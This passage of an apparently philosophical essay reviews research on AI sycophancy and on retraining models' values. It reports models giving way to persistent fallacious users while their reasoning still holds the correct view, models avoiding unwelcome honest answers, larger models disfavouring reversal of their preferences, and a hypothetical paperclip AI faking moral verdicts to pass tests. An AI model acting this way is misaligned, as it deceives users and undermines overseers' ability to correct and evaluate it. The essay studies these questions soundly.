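The best test would give a model a good argument and a bad one for the same moral conclusion, and compare their effects with that of mere insistence. None of these experiments does quite that. Geng and colleagues come closest, because they compared several ways of persuading. Giving information changed GPT-5's answers in 72.7 per cent of cases, against 64.4 per cent for appeals to what prominent people think, but the two methods worked equally well on GPT-OSS-120B. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions instead of moral ones, found that longer reasoning persuaded models more often, and that nearly all the models accepted a counterargument more often when it came from a user in conversation than when they judged the two answers side by side. The way the counterargument was presented shouldn't have made a difference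 if only its quality mattered.

### Giving way to bad arguments

Models also give way to deliberately bad reasoning. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a confidently mistaken user who never backed down. This simulated user could argue for up to 25 turns, choosing from 23 kinds of fallacy and plain contradiction. In one of their two tests, 100 requests for advice took a stereotype for granted, and the researchers counted how often the model being tested ended up asserting the stereotype as a general truth.

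| Model | Gave way within 5 turns | Gave way within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 62% |

Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. Across both tests, Tang and colleagues found that when these models gave way, their reasoning still contained the correct view in 50 to 89 per cent of the turns analysed. In one case about traffic lights, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing with the user would be a lie, but agreed anyway.

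If written reasoning is a fair guide to what a model accepts, these models changed their answers without changing their views. A plan expressivist can describe a similar change in a moral verdict. Suppose a model's main aim is to please whoever it is talking to. A user's insistence is then a relevant fact for the model, as the frozen furnace was for the AI at the power station, and the model may reverse its reply without changing any aim. It would presumably give the opposite verdict to the next user if that user insisted on it.

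### How often do models resist users in real use?

Few users argue with a model for 25 turns. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied the values that Claude expresses in real conversations. It counted any normative consideration that Claude stated or showed in its responses as a value, and identified more than 3,000 values in conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5. Claude supported users' values much more often than it resisted them, and it rarely resisted them openly.

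How often a model resists users depends heavily on what they ask, since someone who wants help with a cover letter seldom gives it anything to resist. A low overall rate therefore doesn't show that the model gives in easily. To measure firmness, we would need to know how often Claude held its position in conversations where its values conflicted with the user's, and whether the user gave it a good reason to change.

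A model may also avoid such conflicts when it can. Wang and colleagues let 20 models choose which of two questions to answer. All 20 tended to avoid requests for ethical judgments, and they also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Users normally choose the questions, so real conversations wouldn't reveal this preference.

### Persuading and retraining

Developers can change a model's preferences without argument by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), for example, describes training an open model to have specific levels of risk tolerance, after which its choices closely matched the targets.

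Mazeika and colleagues propose doing something similar with values. They trained a model to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, which reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training. They also found that larger models gave lower rankings than smaller models did to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed, though they don't take this to show that present models actively resist such changes.

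The engineer could retrain the AI at the power station to care about patients. She would think it had given up a mistake, so to her the result would be as good as persuasion. But the AI would have no reason to accept the change beforehand, since caring about patients would lead it to make fewer paperclips. The training would change what the AI counts as a reason without appealing to anything it already counted as one.

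Training by explanation is harder to classify. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values it wants Claude to have. The company writes that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses it to produce artificial training examples and to rank responses. The document contains some firm rules, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, but mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. For example, Anthropic asks Claude to give priority for now to not undermining human oversight, because current models may have mistaken views or flawed values.

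If someone gives a model this explanation in conversation and the model changes its plan because of it, that is persuasion. When the same explanation is used in training, the training makes highly ranked responses more likely whether or not the model would have found the explanation convincing. A developer could use the same method to train the opposite conduct with bad explanations.

One could reply that parents do much the same. They give a small child reasons she can't yet assess, and praise her for acting on them. When she is older, she can examine those reasons and may decide they are good. A model could likewise come to accept a reason through training and later apply it to cases its developers never thought of. Whether the reason is good is a separate question from how the model came to have it, as it is for concerns that evolution gave us. So a trained model can have reasons for its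 plans even if the training that produced them wasn't an argument.

Developers could test how much the explanations contribute by training copies of a model to behave in the same way, giving one copy good explanations, another bad ones and a third none. If all three then handled new cases equally well, the quality of the explanations would seem to have made no difference. If the copy given good explanations did best, that would be encouraging but not decisive, because a good explanation also contains more information about what to do in new cases.

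Training a model to argue well doesn't necessarily improve its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a small model for moral arguments that it judged better than its other attempts. After this training, it reversed its verdict on difficult dilemmas 6.6 per cent of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the options, down from 14.3 per cent. But when they presented everyday conflicts from each side in turn, it still agreed with whoever was telling the story in 44 per cent of cases, almost as often as before. It also became slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables.

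### From language models to the AI at the power station

Language models have learned from human writing, so an argument about suffering may appeal to something that already affects their choices. If a model approves of a blackout but changes its verdict when it is told that the hospital has no generator, it may have given patients some weight all along, like the careless nurse who responds to her colleague's anger. Even if every present model responded perfectly to good moral arguments, that wouldn't show that an argument could change the verdict of the AI with alien plans, which has no concern for people.

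We can't learn much about that AI from the models' weaknesses either. A model that gives way to a user's feelings or persistence probably does so because its training rewarded agreement. The AI at the power station wants only paperclips, so a user who repeated herself for 25 turns wouldn't get it to agree unless agreeing was useful to it. The finding that larger models have more consistent preferences also doesn't show that future systems will have alien aims, because consistent preferences can serve humane aims just as well.

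Tests of moral verdicts might not detect an AI with alien plans. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. An AI with alien plans would have stable commitments, but to making paperclips. If it knew which arguments people consider good, it could revise its moral verdicts whenever it heard one and still plan to cut the power.
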